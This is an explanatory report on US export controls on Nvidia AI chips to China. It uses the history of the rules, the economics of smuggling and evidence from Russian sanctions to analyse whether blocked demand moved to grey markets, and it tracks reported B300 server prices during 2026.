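# Do US restrictions on AI chip sales push Chinese demand into grey markets? The theory and the evidence

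## What the United States restricts and how Chinese buyers obtain computing power

Since October 2022 the United States has barred the sale of its most capable artificial-intelligence chips to China unless the seller first gets a government licence, and it denies licences for the best chips by default. These rules are export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sells or passes on listed goods to certain countries, companies or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Chinese companies and universities have continued to acquire the banned chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, and resellers inside China sell them openly at several times the American price. Critics of the controls infer that the ban has mostly shifted Chinese demand from Nvidia to these resellers. Testing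 that inference requires knowing what the rules forbid, which has changed many times in four years, and what other options blocked buyers have.

### AI chips and why buyers want Nvidia's

The chips in question are graphics processing units, or GPUs. They were first built to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games, which requires a huge number of small multiplications at the same time, as does AI. Training a model means adjusting its billions of numbers a little at a time as it processes a very large body of text or images. Each use of the finished model requires the same kind of arithmetic, but less of it.

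A training run that uses 10,000 chips for three months would take 2,500 years on a single chip, so developers connect thousands of chips and split the work among them. The speed of the links between chips then matters almost as much as the speed of the chips themselves. A popular model needs thousands more chips to answer its users. The chips are usually sold in servers of eight rather than individually.

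The American company AMD also makes AI chips, as do Huawei, Cambricon and several other Chinese companies, but buyers prefer Nvidia's for their speed, supply and software. The technology writer Poe Zhao told AFP that Nvidia's chips still make top-level work faster and easier but are "no longer the only path" (The Straits Times, *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, said Chinese developers can narrow the gap by using a larger number of Chinese chips and paying for the extra electricity, which is cheap in China.

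Supply may be the harder limit. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a special kind of fast memory whose sale to China BIS restricted in December 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) cites experts who regard this memory as a key chokepoint for Huawei's production. Software is also a limit, because most AI code runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and must be rewritten and retested for another maker's chips. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) asserts that Chinese developers will pay whatever it takes to stay with CUDA, but this is a commentator's interpretation of their motives and isn't based on a survey of buyers. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips.

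The table lists the Nvidia chips that matter most for the Chinese market, with each chip's capacity relative to the H100 and its status under US law for a buyer in China as of December 2026.

| Chip | Announced | Capacity (H100 = 1) | US legal status for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | about 0.3 | Licence needed; within the limits for case-by-case review |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | Licence needed; within the limits for case-by-case review |
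| H20 | 2023 | about 0.14 | Licence needed; BIS approved sales in August 2025 |
| H200 | 2023 | 1, with more and faster memory | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | 2024 | about 2.3 | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| B300 | 2025 | about 3.4 | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| RTX 6000 Pro | 2025 | about 0.5 | Licence needed; within the limits for case-by-case review |

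The capacities are based on total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses. TPP is roughly a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review (2026) put the H100 and H200 at 15,832, the B200 at about 36,000 and the B300 at about 54,000. The H20 figure is an industry analyst's estimate reported in Mobile World Live's *Nvidia to write off $5.5B as US expands chip curbs*. The figures for the A100 and the RTX 6000 Pro, a card for workstations and servers, are calculated from Nvidia's published peak speeds.

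Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one H100, so an eight-chip B300 server comes to about 27 H100e. Much of the B300's lead over the B200 comes from arithmetic at very low precision, and the two chips are close at the higher precision common in training. Analysts can therefore get different totals for the same shipment, depending on the precision they use to compare chips.

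### The rules in order

BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. The rules on AI chips took effect two weeks later and required licences for chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with one another above a set rate, including the A100 and H100. Companion restrictions covered the machinery China would need to make such chips itself. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with the links between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. These versions were legal, and good enough that DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

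A year later BIS closed that gap. The rules it released on 17 October 2023, which took effect a month later, dropped link speed as a test and relied on TPP and on performance density, which is processing performance relative to the size of the chip. The A800 and H800 now needed licences too. For China, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial, meaning that the agency would refuse a licence unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. The licence requirement also applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence too. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) counts 43 countries to which shipments now required a licence. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were not among them, so a company there without a Chinese parent could still buy Nvidia's best chips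 without one.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new ceiling. It has a small fraction of the H100's processing speed but fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 too, Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The administration said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July, about three months into the ban, it said it would approve sales, and in August it did so in return for 15% of the proceeds.

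The bigger reversal came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a 25% cut. The H200 has about seven times the processing capacity of the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips, such as the H200, below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Under the new policy, the seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American order, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the goods first. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, so an application to send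 an H200 to China from a warehouse in Malaysia still faces the presumption of denial.

Factories in Taiwan make the chips, but the testing rule brings them to the United States, where the government collects the 25% as an import tariff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) says this arrangement may be open to legal challenge, because the export-control statute forbids fees connected with licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It adds that the companies best placed to sue may not want to, because they could lose the licences if they won.

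Nvidia had its first licence to sell H200 chips to China by February 2026. The US eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), though Beijing placed its own limits on imports. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping the H200 or related chips to China, although it still has legal permission from the US to sell them there.

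Renting computing power was the other large gap. Through remote access, a developer in Shenzhen can use chips in a Malaysian data centre without any chip crossing the Chinese border. BIS had long advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited the practice as part of a worldwide licensing system, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That left a warning, described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies would count as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use.

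The replacement came on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that the supplier knows will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is 758 H100s, or 223 B300s, which would fit in 28 servers. A data centre that already serves Chinese customers on that scale has 90 days to get a licence to continue. If a data centre will not identify its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows who they are.

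The same rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the countries where the government sees the greatest risk that buyers will send chips on to China. Recipients with American parent companies are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates now require a licence too, with an exception for preapproved firms.

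Some renting is still allowed because small customers fall below the threshold, systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, and the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. BIS now maintains that since 2023 its rules have required a licence for chips going to a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. On that reading, some business the industry thought lawful broke the rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the agency has the statutory power for all of this, given that it had pressed Congress for a bill granting that power, which never passed.

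### What the government says the controls are for

The core aims of the US restrictions have stayed the same, though the emphasis has shifted somewhat. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the first rules, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists weapons of mass destruction, faster military decision-making and human rights abuses as the uses officials feared. The stated aim of the October 2023 rule was to restrict "China's ability to obtain critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities". The Commerce Department's November 2026 statement on remote access was about enforcement. The department said existing restrictions should not be "circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", as quoted in Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*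 (2026).

The H200 rule has a different emphasis, citing "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and the security benefits of American leadership in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, defended the sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Policymakers can want to keep chips from the Chinese military, stay ahead of China in AI generally, and keep Chinese developers buying American products, but these goals conflict, and a given quantity of smuggled chips undermines some of them more than others. The government has never said how much computing power China could have before the policy counted as a failure.

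### What a blocked buyer can do

A Chinese company that wants Nvidia's best chips but is no longer allowed to buy them can buy smuggled ones, rent computing power abroad, buy the weaker chips that the United States permits, buy Chinese-made chips, or go without. Most large companies do several of these at once.

Suppose a firm in Malaysia orders fifty servers, tells the manufacturer they are for its own data centre, and then ships them to Shenzhen, where a dealer sells them to an AI start-up. Smuggling is the movement of the chips into China in breach of US export controls. Diversion is the step at which the Malaysian firm redirects servers it bought on ordinary terms. The grey market is the resale inside China of chips that arrived without the required licence. It is "grey" because that resale breaks no Chinese law. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* (2026)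 notes that nothing bars local vendors from selling such chips. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), whose reporters met middlemen in Asia, found that people in China regard it as simply a market. Journalists sometimes also use "grey market" for renting computing power abroad, which confuses two routes that work differently and fall under different rules.

A developer can use the newest chips by renting them, which most lawyers thought was legal until November 2026. The chips that US rules allow Chinese companies to buy have changed from the A800 and H800 to the H20 and then the H200, and at times there have been none to buy. Chinese companies need no American licence to buy Chinese-made chips at home from a Chinese maker, although BIS has warned that using Huawei's chips may itself breach US rules because of how Huawei had them made. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in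 Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that domestic makers would take 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026.

A company can also go without new chips and train a smaller model, train it later, or keep its old chips running for longer. Unlike the other options, this leaves no invoice or customs record.

Testing the claim that demand shifted to the grey market requires an estimate of the displacement share, which is the fraction of the purchases blocked by a restriction that reappears as grey-market purchases. In a hypothetical example, a rule blocks purchases of 1,000,000 H100e in a year. Buyers replace 150,000 with smuggled chips, 350,000 by renting abroad, 100,000 with permitted chips and 200,000 with Chinese chips, and don't replace the remaining 200,000. The displacement share is only 15%, but the smuggling is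 still a very large business, enough to prompt prosecutions and newspaper investigations.

A count of smuggled chips therefore shows little until it is divided by the purchases that the rule prevented. Nobody can observe those purchases, so any figure for them depends on a guess about what Chinese companies would have bought without the rule. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, has said that China's AI chip market could reach about $50 billion in the coming years, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. He was lobbying for permission to sell there, and a high estimate helped his case.

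The displacement share can also change when smuggling has not become easier. If the remote-access rule works, the renters in the invented case can no longer rent computing power. The share then rises from 15% to 25% if 100,000 H100e of their demand shifts to smuggled chips, but stays at 15% if they all buy from Huawei or give up.

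## What economic theory predicts when a sale is banned

In economists' terms, a ban on selling chips to China raises the cost of supply and leaves demand unchanged. A developer in Hangzhou that would have paid $400,000 for an eight-chip server the day before the ban would still pay that much the day after, because the server would do the same work, but no company could lawfully ship it one. Economists have studied this situation for decades, mostly in markets for drugs, cigarettes and goods under high tariffs. Their models give fairly definite predictions when it is known how easily smugglers can get more chips and how sharply buyers cut back as the price rises, but both are hard to observe for AI chips.

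### What a smuggler has to charge

Suppose anyone willing to take the risk can start smuggling servers, and can buy as many as they like abroad at the ordinary price. If the price in China is high enough to make smuggling profitable, newcomers enter and undercut one another until smugglers only just cover their costs. Those costs include the servers that never arrive. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, worked out the resulting price for illegal drugs, and their formula fits servers with little change:

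p = (c + k + sF) / (1 − s)

Here p is the break-even price in China, c is what the smuggler pays for a server, and k is the cost of handling it (freight, false paperwork, middlemen's fees). The chance that the authorities seize a given server is s, and F is the penalty for each seized server, with prison time converted into money. The formula divides by 1 − s because the smuggler has to recover the losses on seized servers by selling the ones that get through.

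In an example with invented figures, a smuggler buys ten servers at the American price of $400,000 each and spends $50,000 on handling for each one. The authorities seize one server in five and impose a $500,000 penalty each time. The smuggler therefore spends $4 million on servers, $500,000 on handling and $1 million on penalties, and has eight servers left to sell. To break even, the smuggler must sell them for $5.5 million, or $687,500 each, which is about 1.7 times the American price. Of the $287,500 premium on each server sold, $50,000 covers its handling, $112,500 covers the seized servers and $125,000 covers penalties.

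At that price, smugglers break even on average, because they make $237,500 on each server that gets through, lose $950,000 on each one that doesn't, and get four through for every one they lose. Journalists are more likely to meet the smugglers who got through. Becker and colleagues point out that successful smugglers even earn more when penalties rise, because the price has to rise enough to cover the losses of those who get caught. A reseller's large margin is therefore poor evidence that enforcement is weak.

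Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, estimated what smugglers would need to charge to break even, at a time when there was still little smuggling to study. If many shell companies placed small orders with distributors, they estimated, smuggling costs would reduce the computing power a Chinese buyer got per dollar by 20%, equivalent to paying 1.25 times the normal price. If a few real cloud companies acted as fronts and ordered in bulk, the reduction would be only 3%. These estimates were extremely uncertain, with a range of 0.4% to 96% for the shell companies. They added that smugglers might be able to charge far more than the break-even price.

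Resellers in China charge several times the American price, but the break-even formula gives prices that high only with implausible inputs. If the other hypothetical figures stay the same, the authorities would have to seize 37% of all smuggled servers to produce a price ratio of 2.5, and 62% to produce a ratio of 5. If they still seized only 20%, a ratio of 5 would require a penalty of $5.75 million per server. Some smugglers may fear prison that much, but there is a simpler explanation.

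### When smugglers can't get enough chips

A cigarette smuggler can fill a truck at any wholesaler, but only a few companies make Nvidia's best servers, and an unknown firm in Malaysia can't order five thousand of them without someone asking questions. Suppose Chinese buyers would take 1,000 servers a month at the American price, but smugglers can deliver only 250. Buyers then bid up the price until they want only 250 servers a month, and the smugglers' costs no longer affect the price.

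If total spending stays the same at any price, this happens at four times the American price, or $1.6 million. The break-even price is still $687,500, so the other $912,500 is scarcity profit. It goes to whoever controls the bottleneck, perhaps a company with a good account at a server maker, or an employee there who approves orders without asking questions.

In this market, a change in price doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the cost of smuggling. If the cost of smuggling a server rises by $100,000, the price stays at $1.6 million and the smugglers earn less. If Chinese companies raise a lot of money for AI and want twice as many servers, the price rises even if the restrictions and their enforcement stay the same. Becker and colleagues separate the costs a ban imposes on users from those it imposes on suppliers. Buying a smuggled server breaks no Chinese law, but a large company may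 worry about losing its American suppliers or getting the server repaired. These worries reduce what it will pay, so the price and the quantity sold fall together. A falling price ratio could therefore mean either that smuggling has become easier or that buyers have become less willing to buy smuggled servers.

Becker and colleagues also consider smugglers whose costs differ. The least efficient smuggler still in business sets the price, and the more efficient ones profit from the difference between that price and their own costs. They conclude that targeting the large, efficient suppliers can be a wasteful way to reduce consumption, because it mostly reduces those suppliers' profits, whereas pressure on the least efficient ones raises the price. This advice is doubtful for AI servers, because if one large diverter has a relationship with a manufacturer that nobody else can copy, closing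 that route takes its servers off the Chinese market.

### How much a premium cuts purchases

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. A simple demand curve with the same elasticity at every price is

Q = A × P^(−e)

where Q is the number of servers bought, P is the price ratio, e is the elasticity and A is the number buyers would take at the American price. P^(−e) is then the fraction of purchases that survives the premium. If the ban has stopped legal sales altogether, that fraction is also the displacement share, since every surviving purchase is a grey-market one.

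The table gives purchases and total spending as percentages of what they would have been at the American price.

| Elasticity | Purchases at a price ratio of 2.5 | Spending at 2.5 | Purchases at a price ratio of 5 | Spending at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 158% | 45% | 224% |
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 63% | 9% | 45% |

A company with a fixed budget for servers has an elasticity of 1. Its $100 million buys 250 servers at $400,000 each, 100 at $1 million or 50 at $2 million. When the price rises, a company with an elasticity of 0.5 increases its budget so that it can buy more servers than a fixed budget would allow. A company with an elasticity of 1.5 shifts some of its server budget to something else.

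These elasticities are assumptions. Becker and colleagues found no reliable estimates even for illegal drugs, which economists have studied much longer, though the figures they cite cluster around one-half. A single elasticity is also unlikely to hold over the whole range from $400,000 to $2 million.

Still, the formula can be used to find how low the elasticity must be for a given share of blocked purchases to survive. For half to survive at a price ratio of 2.5, the elasticity must be no higher than 0.76. At a ratio of 5, the limit is 0.43, a little below the typical figure for drugs. For nine-tenths to survive at a ratio of 5, the elasticity must be below 0.07, which means that doubling the price of a server would deter only about one purchase in twenty. So if resellers charge five times the American price and nearly all the blocked demand has moved to them, buyers must be almost insensitive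 to price.

The number A can also change. If an AI boom triples it, then at a price ratio of 5 and an elasticity of 1, Chinese companies buy 60% as many servers as they did before the ban, but only a fifth as many as they would have bought without it. The number of smuggled chips can therefore rise year after year while the displacement share stays the same or falls.

### What substitutes do to demand

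Elasticity of demand depends on what else the buyer can get. Suppose a start-up can rent B300s in Malaysia for 1.5 times the American purchase price over the life of a server. It won't pay $1 million for a smuggled server unless having the machine in its own building is worth a lot to it. If every buyer could rent without limit on those terms, the grey-market price ratio couldn't stay far above 1.5.

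A high ratio therefore suggests that the remaining buyers can't easily switch. Their data may have to stay in China, or their code may run only on Nvidia's software. These buyers are the least sensitive to price, so others who wanted chips before the ban may behave differently.

Close substitutes raise the elasticity and so lower the displacement share, but a lower share doesn't mean that China goes without computing power. At a price ratio of 5 and an elasticity of 1.5, purchases of the banned chip fall by 91%, but all of the missing buyers might be renting the same chip abroad. The demand formula shows how many buyers leave the grey market, but not whether they get computing power elsewhere.

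Elasticity also changes with time. Rewriting code for Huawei's chips takes a while, so buyers should be less sensitive to price just after a ban than two years later. But Grunewald and Aird expected smuggling to become more attractive over time, because the October 2022 rules set fixed performance limits and the legal chips would therefore fall further behind the best ones each year. The US government has since eased restrictions on one substitute, the H200, and restricted another, remote access. Removing a substitute increases demand for smuggled servers and makes it less elastic, so if the remote-access rule works, grey-market prices should rise even if smuggling is no harder than before.

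### Why tougher enforcement can raise smugglers' revenue

Suppose the authorities in the earlier example seize 30% of smuggled servers instead of 20%. The break-even price rises by a quarter, from $687,500 to about $857,000, and smugglers sell fewer servers. Whether they take in more or less money depends on the elasticity of demand, e, written here as a positive number. Becker and colleagues show that for a small change in costs, the percentage change in revenue is (1 − e) times the percentage change in price. Tougher enforcement therefore raises revenue if e is below 1 and lowers it if e is above 1.

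Suppose smugglers were delivering 1,000 servers a month and taking in $688 million. With an elasticity of 0.5, they now deliver 896 and take in $768 million. With an elasticity of 1.5, they deliver 718 and take in $616 million.

Fewer servers reach China in both cases, even when the smugglers' revenue grows. The number of servers they divert can also grow. Smugglers have to buy 1,250 servers a month to deliver 1,000 when the authorities seize one in five, and 1,279 to deliver 896 when the authorities seize three in ten. Monthly seizures rise from 250 to 384. Reporters would see a busier trade, with more money and more arrests, even though Chinese buyers got 10% fewer servers.

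The same arithmetic applies when smugglers can't get enough chips. If tighter checks cut deliveries from 250 servers to 200 and the elasticity of demand is below 1, the price rises enough to increase total revenue. A cartel of smugglers would therefore withhold servers to raise the price until demand became elastic. For this reason, Becker and colleagues think the low elasticity of demand for drugs is evidence that no monopolist runs the trade.

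They also calculate that, with an elasticity of one-half, a war on drugs is worthwhile only if the harm drug use does to others is more than twice its value to the users. This calculation counts the users' enjoyment as a benefit and the traffickers' expenses as a cost to society. The US government has no reason to count a Chinese developer's benefit or a smuggler's expenses in the same way, so the conclusion doesn't apply to chips. The results on prices and revenue still apply, because they don't depend on whose welfare is counted.

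Becker and colleagues would rather tax a legal product than ban it. In the example with one seizure in five, a tax of just under $287,500 on a legal $400,000 server would hold purchases at about the level the ban achieves. It would also put smugglers out of business, and the government would collect the premium. Washington's 25% charge on the H200 is much lower. On these figures, it would raise the legal price to $500,000, well below what smugglers need to charge, so smuggling should disappear while total purchases rise.

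### What follows from a premium

A ban on sellers gives buyers no reason to want the product less. BIS only needs Chinese buyers to get fewer chips, which can happen even if demand is unchanged. People who think the controls have failed sometimes argue that bans create premiums rather than ending demand, but continued demand alone doesn't show that the controls have failed.

A grey-market premium is evidence both that demand persists and that the ban restricts supply. If Chinese companies could get around the ban without difficulty, none would pay $1.6 million for a server they could get for $400,000, and the ratio of the two prices would be close to 1. There would be no grey-market price to report if nobody could get around the ban.

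Defenders of the controls can also overstate their case here, because a price ratio alone doesn't determine a quantity. With a ratio of 4, the displacement share is 50% if the elasticity is 0.5, 25% if it is 1, and 13% if it is 1.5. Some of the price gap may also have causes other than the ban, such as Chinese taxes or a worldwide shortage.

### What traders do when the rules give them a reason to cheat

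The formal theory of smuggling began with *A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling* (Bhagwati and Hansen, 1973), which studied tariffs. When a government taxes an import, smuggled and legal goods can sell side by side, and smugglers have to match the legal price. The country can then end up worse off than if nobody smuggled, because consumers pay the same price while the government loses revenue and smugglers use up resources on hidden compartments and night-time boats. Jensen, Thursby and Thursby later built a model in which tougher enforcement can also make a country worse off, and found the model consistent with cigarette smuggling in the United States between 1975 and 1982.

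A tariff limits the premium a smuggler can charge, because nobody will pay 40% extra to avoid a 30% tax. An outright ban sets no such limit, so only substitutes and buyers' budgets hold the price down. Research on tariffs therefore helps little in predicting how high grey-market prices will go, but it shows how readily traders change their routes.

The best-known case involves goods that reached mainland China through Hong Kong, which Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2008) studied in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*. China charged the same tariff whether a product came directly or through Hong Kong, so the longer route offered no lawful tariff saving. Yet the higher the tariff on a product, the larger the share that went through Hong Kong. Using data for 1996 to 2001 from 29 exporting countries, the researchers estimated that each extra percentage point of tariff raised that share by 0.29 points.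 The estimate fell to 0.11 when they looked only at changes in the tariff on the same product over time.

They found no such pattern among products that nearly always entered China under a legal exemption, which left importers no tariff to evade. That makes evasion a much more convincing explanation than a general advantage of Hong Kong's middlemen. They attribute about a quarter of the trade through Hong Kong to evasion.

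Their method works because traders declared the goods somewhere. The effect weakened at the highest tariffs, and they suggest that traders facing those tariffs may have turned to outright smuggling, which does not appear in trade statistics. The method would miss smuggled AI servers for the same reason.

### Sanctioned chips in Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned the export of many products to it, including chips. Data on these bans provide the closest thing to a measured displacement share. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) combines the lists of sanctioned products with Russian customs records up to the end of 2023. Imports of a product from countries that had banned its sale fell by 62% compared with trade that no country had sanctioned. Imports of the same products through friendlier places such as China, Turkey and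 Hong Kong rose by about 150%, and nearly all of the increase was goods made elsewhere and passed on. Across all routes, Russia's imports of sanctioned products fell by 27%, so rerouting made up for about half of the loss.

Chip imports held up much better than the average. Direct shipments from the sanctioning countries fell almost to zero, but the total value of Russia's semiconductor imports rose to about twice its 2021 level. Egorov and colleagues caution that the war itself increased Russia's demand for chips. They also found no significant fall in imports of the components that Ukrainian intelligence identifies as critical for weapons. Bloomberg's *Most of Russia’s War Chips Are Made by US and European Companies* (2024) put Russia's imports of advanced American and European chips at more than $1 billion in 2023.

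The US Commerce Department estimated that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70%, but a Reuters review of customs records found that the declared value of its chip imports had risen sharply (The Moscow Times, 2024). In principle both could be right, since value is price times quantity. But if the quantity fell by 70% while the value doubled, the average price must have risen almost sevenfold.

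The evidence on prices suggests a much smaller increase than the Commerce Department's figure. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues found that the unit values of Western-brand goods reaching Russia rose by up to 35 percentage points more than those of similar goods under neutral brands. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, calculate that Russia's overall import prices rose 15.7% in one quarter of 2022. TechSpot reported that suppliers told Russian buyers to expect price increases of 10 to 12% in 2025 for ordinary Intel and AMD processors. Either the Commerce Department's figure is too high or it covers different chips.

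Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, studied 50 types of war-critical goods and found that by 2025 Russia was paying Chinese suppliers about 300% more than their other customers paid. That average covers everything from ball bearings to machine tools, and chips had among the smallest premiums. Across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above world prices for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that such results depend heavily on how one treats outliers and mixes of products. They also find that Russia's total imports of these goods fell by more than half in value for an extended period, so the controls did restrict trade in the listed goods as a whole.

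Russia's experience with chips fits the case in which smugglers can get as many as they can sell. Most of these chips are small, cheap parts that many distributors stock, so if the police close one trading company in Hong Kong, another can open. Prices stay near the smugglers' costs, and much of the demand is met. Evasion was widespread in Russia, but the mark-up was modest. Resellers in China charge several times the American price for AI servers, which suggests that those are much harder to obtain. This difference weakens the argument, sometimes made by critics of the controls on China, that Russia proves smugglers can always supply banned chips.

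### How to tell displacement from denial

Buyers who are blocked from purchasing chips can turn to the grey market, use other computing power or do without. The table describes what each response would look like if it accounted for nearly all of the blocked purchases.

| Observation | Buyers moved to the grey market | Buyers moved to rented, permitted or Chinese computing power | Buyers went without |
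|---|---|---|---|
| Price ratio | Close to smugglers' break-even | No higher than the substitutes allow | Far above break-even for years |
| Smuggled chips compared with blocked purchases | About as many | Few | Few |
| Nvidia's sales to neighbouring countries | Rise by about as much as sales to China fall | Rise if buyers rent there | Little change |
| US allows a comparable chip | Smuggling falls; total purchases change little | Renting and sales of Chinese chips fall | Total purchases jump |
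| Police close a large smuggling route | Price rises briefly, until other smugglers step in | Little effect on anyone's computing power | Price of the few smuggled chips rises and stays high |
| Chinese developers | Train on time, on banned chips | Train on time, on other hardware or abroad | Train smaller models, or train late |

The real outcome is bound to be a mixture, and some rows are weaker evidence than they look. Nvidia's sales to Malaysia could rise because of either smuggling or renting, and telling the two apart requires some record of where the servers are now. Developers may also train on time because they have found ways to use fewer chips, in which case we can infer little from their schedules about how many chips they have.

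Allowing sales of a previously banned chip is the closest thing to an experiment, because the rule changes on a known date and the buyers stay the same. The H200 should have provided such a test in 2026, but Beijing limited imports of it. Low sales could therefore mean that Chinese companies already had the computing power they wanted, or only that the import limits stopped them from buying more.

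## What grey-market prices show

Prices are the most cited evidence about the grey market because Chinese dealers quote them freely and reporters can collect them easily. In the year to December 2026, the quoted price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 4 million yuan (roughly $570,000) to about 22 million yuan ($3.3 million). Several groups of reporters found similar increases. It is less clear how far the price now exceeds the American price and how many buyers pay it.

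### Where the figures come from

Most of the dozens of articles that repeat these prices draw on four news organizations, each of which spoke to a handful of traders. In April, four industry sources told Reuters that a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan, up from about 4 million late the year before, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. In June, "multiple" traders told the Financial Times that the price was a little over 8 million yuan, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reports that a Washington Post correspondent visited Huaqiangbei, the electronics market in Shenzhen, in late November, when sellers there were asking for $3 million to $3.4 million. The figure of 22 million yuan comes from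 three resellers who told the South China Morning Post that the price had held at that level for a few weeks, up from about 15 million a few months earlier, according to Freedom Bunker.

The Chinese trade press covers the months in between. Leiphone's *B300半年涨三倍* collected quotes from industry insiders at the start of August. *倒卖B300* (谭 and 刘, 2026), an investigation for the business magazine Caijing, followed several middlemen through the autumn. On 9 November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the price at $2.8 million. TMTPost's *华强北B300整机喊到2400万元前夜，DeepSeek摊开了国产推理算力的经济账* has the highest quotes. An agent in Huaqiangbei asked for 24 million yuan, and the head of a Chinese chip company said the price was approaching 30 million. That executive sells a competing product and so has a reason to make Nvidia's look expensive.

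| Date | Price of an eight-chip B300 server | In dollars at that date | Who reported it, and on what basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4m yuan | $0.57m | Reuters, four sources looking back from April |
| April 2026 | about 7m yuan | $1.0m | Reuters, the same four sources |
| June | over 8m yuan | $1.2m | Financial Times, "multiple" traders |
| Early August | over 12m yuan | $1.8m | Leiphone, several insiders, quotes for servers in stock |
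| September | over 15m yuan | $2.2m | 谭 and 刘, several traders, quotes for servers in stock |
| 10 October | over 17m yuan | $2.5m | 谭 and 刘, quotes for servers in stock |
| 9 November | (reported in dollars) | $2.8m | Downing |
| Late November | 20m yuan and up | $3.0m to $3.4m | Washington Post, several market sellers |
| Early December | about 22m yuan | $3.3m | South China Morning Post, three resellers |
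| 2 December | 24m yuan | $3.6m | TMTPost, one agent |

Every row is an asking price or a trader's estimate of the going rate, not a documented sale. Still, reporters working separately found similar prices. Reuters' figure is at the top of Caijing's range for April, 5.5 to 7 million yuan. A Huaqiangbei trader named Wu told the Washington Post that a B300 server had cost $2 million two months earlier, about a tenth less than Caijing's figure for September. But dealers also read the news, and may quote a price because it has been widely reported.

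The yuan strengthened over the year from about 7.05 per dollar to 6.66, and some published conversions use old rates. The widely repeated figure of "22 million yuan ($3 million)" implies a rate of 7.3. At the closing rate on 2 December, 22 million yuan was worth $3.3 million.

### Why reports of the premium range from 2.5 to 6 times

The American price is a much bigger problem than the exchange rate, because Nvidia doesn't publish one for these servers. According to The Insider, the Washington Post's figure of $500,000 to $600,000 is an estimate by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The South China Morning Post used third-party listings, which ranged from $770,000 to $1.2 million depending on the manufacturer. The table shows the price ratio for each American price, using both the rounded Chinese price of $3 million and the correctly converted one.

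| American price | Source | Ratio at $3.0m | Ratio at $3.3m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | Washington Post, low end | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| $600,000 | Washington Post, high end | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| $770,000 | South China Morning Post, low end | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| $1,200,000 | South China Morning Post, high end | 2.5 | 2.8 |

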